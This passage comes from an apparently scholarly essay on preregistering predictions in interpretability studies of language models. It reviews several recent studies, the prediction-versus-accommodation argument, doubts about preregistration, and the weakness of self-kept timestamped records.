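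They kept the plan in their own code repository, froze it with a version-control tag, and published it with the code. They found a single attention head that accounted for most of the preference for "she" in models that kept the rule, and ablating it removed that preference. This part of their study comes closest to locating a component, and they labelled it exploratory.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, came closer to registering the effects of ablation. McCann set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a tiny model that checks whether brackets match. Two of them required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of disabling individual parts of the model. The original plan, from an earlier position piece, was to predict these effects from gradients. Across five training runs, the correlation between those predictions and the measured effects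 ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

McCann then replaced the gradient method with one whose predictions are mathematically identical to the measured effect, apart from small numerical errors. The correlation rose above 0.9995, and McCann acknowledges that this pass is a tautology. When the predictions came from one trained model and the measurements from another, the correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, below the threshold of 0.99. The threshold never changed, but this did not prevent the tautological pass because the prediction method could still change. The sample registration therefore fixes the units and the ablation method as well as the size of the drop.

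In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether different vision and language models represent the same images and captions in similar ways. They published a table of every registered prediction, with the failures in bold. For one family of models, they had predicted that a statistical correction would weaken a trend with model size by at least 0.10, but the trend weakened by 0.034. They also listed twelve departures from their plans and seven errors in the design of one of them.

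Shi and colleagues point out that a random selection would have passed one of the tests their prediction passed. They had required that at least 70% of the links two models share be of a certain kind, but links of that kind made up about 85% of all the links in each language model's structure. A theory-of-mind registration could make the same mistake by predicting a "drop of at least 2 points" from ablating a component when ablating almost any other component of the same size lowers the score by 5.

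Mahale's study was also registered, in a tagged version of a public repository. Mahale correctly predicted that the statements would differ in more than 20% of pairs. A second prediction, that they would be no more or less stable than statements from random circuits, failed.

None of these four studies registered a prediction about what ablating a located component would do to a new benchmark. Li and Sreedhar made predictions about training data, McCann about the model's own bracket task, Shi and colleagues about similarity between models, and Mahale about the stability of circuit claims. Tsvilodub and colleagues made six predictions about theory of mind and pragmatics, which are closer in subject, but they predicted only the direction of each effect, not its size. The case for registering the argument from A to B therefore rests on general reasons and on experience with other questions.

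### Whether prediction is worth more than fit

It can seem odd to care when a team made its prediction, since the data would be the same, and the label would fit them equally well, if the team had thought of the prediction after the experiment.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the timing matters indirectly. A researcher who already has all the data can fit a hypothesis to its accidents. If ten points are scattered around a straight line, a sufficiently bendy curve will pass through all ten and then miss the eleventh badly. A researcher who predicted the last few points can't have fitted their random errors, so success suggests that the hypothesis captures something real. But if we can see that a researcher with all the data guarded against overfitting, prediction loses its special advantage. One guard is Akaike's criterion,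 which scores a model by

$$\log L - k$$

where $L$ is the probability the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. A bendy curve gains on the first term and loses on the second.

A role label can overfit by collecting exceptions. Suppose a team finds that ablating C harms performance on irony and deception but not on hints, and concludes that C serves "theory of mind, except where stock phrases are enough". Each exception fits one more known result, much as an extra parameter does. However, nobody knows how to count the parameters in "theory of mind", and readers rarely see the analyses a team tried and dropped. Hitchcock and Sober's reasoning implies that a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit under these conditions. Their reasoning also allows teams to publish the results of every defensible analysis instead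 of registering a prediction, as Mahale did. Readers can then see whether the label holds only under a few favourable analyses.

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) are more sceptical. They argue that researchers can learn about a theory from a statistical test only to the extent that the statistical model matches the theory. Registering the test does little good when the match is poor, and they see little reason to expect registration to lead researchers to better theories.

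The sample registration is open to this criticism. No account of theory of mind implies that ablating 2,000 units should lower the score by 10 points rather than 7. If the drop were 7, the team would learn that it had guessed the size wrong, but little about theory of mind. The prediction that the model will misreport what Ana believes but still give the code that opens the door is better, because it follows from what the label means.

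Mahale's study shows that a registered test can pass and still mislead. Mahale predicted that the statements about circuits would disagree at least 10 percentage points more often than the circuits' answers did. The overall gap was 33 points. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the gap fell short of 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six the answers disagreed more often than the statements. Mahale reported both results to avoid giving the wrong impression.

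Some evidence supports a more modest benefit. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports a study in which machine-learning researchers used a short registration template for a practice problem and were interviewed about it. Several might have reported biased estimates of accuracy if they hadn't kept to the plan. Less biased estimates are useful, but they don't answer Szollosi and colleagues' doubt about theories.

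Registering a prediction does not remove a shortcut that tests A and B share. If component C matches stock phrases that appear in both tests, the score on B will fall as the team predicted, but the odds between theory of mind and the shortcut will not change. Similarly, if this model never needed theory of mind for the stories, a registration based on them will test the wrong component. Registration can commit the team to running the door log test and reporting the result, but someone must first think of that test.

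### Who keeps the record

Mahale, Li and Sreedhar, and Shi and colleagues all kept their own records, which is a weakness because anyone can set the date on a version-control entry, move a tag or change a file's creation time. Such records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty, as Shi and colleagues' list of departures shows. In one experiment, the only evidence that they froze the predictions before computing the scores is the files' creation times, because their automatic check had looked in an unused folder. In another, someone edited a script after its output existed, without logging the change.

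A public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, keeps a dated copy of the plan that the researchers can't alter. The copy shows that the plan existed on a certain day, but not that the experiment hadn't already been run. This matters more for ablation than for a medical trial, which takes years and involves many people who would know if it had already started. Ablation studies can be much quicker. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the finished paper 12 August. A single ablation can take minutes, so a team could try it privately and then register the result as a prediction.

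The best protection is a test that the team could not have run before registering its prediction. Li and Sreedhar trained 18 more models and set them aside for a later replication, though readers have only their word that nobody has examined them. For a theory-of-mind component, the team could post its list of units and its rules, and a second group could then write the door logs and keep them private until the ablated model has answered. The team could also register its method of locating units instead of a list, and promise to apply it to a model that no one has released yet.
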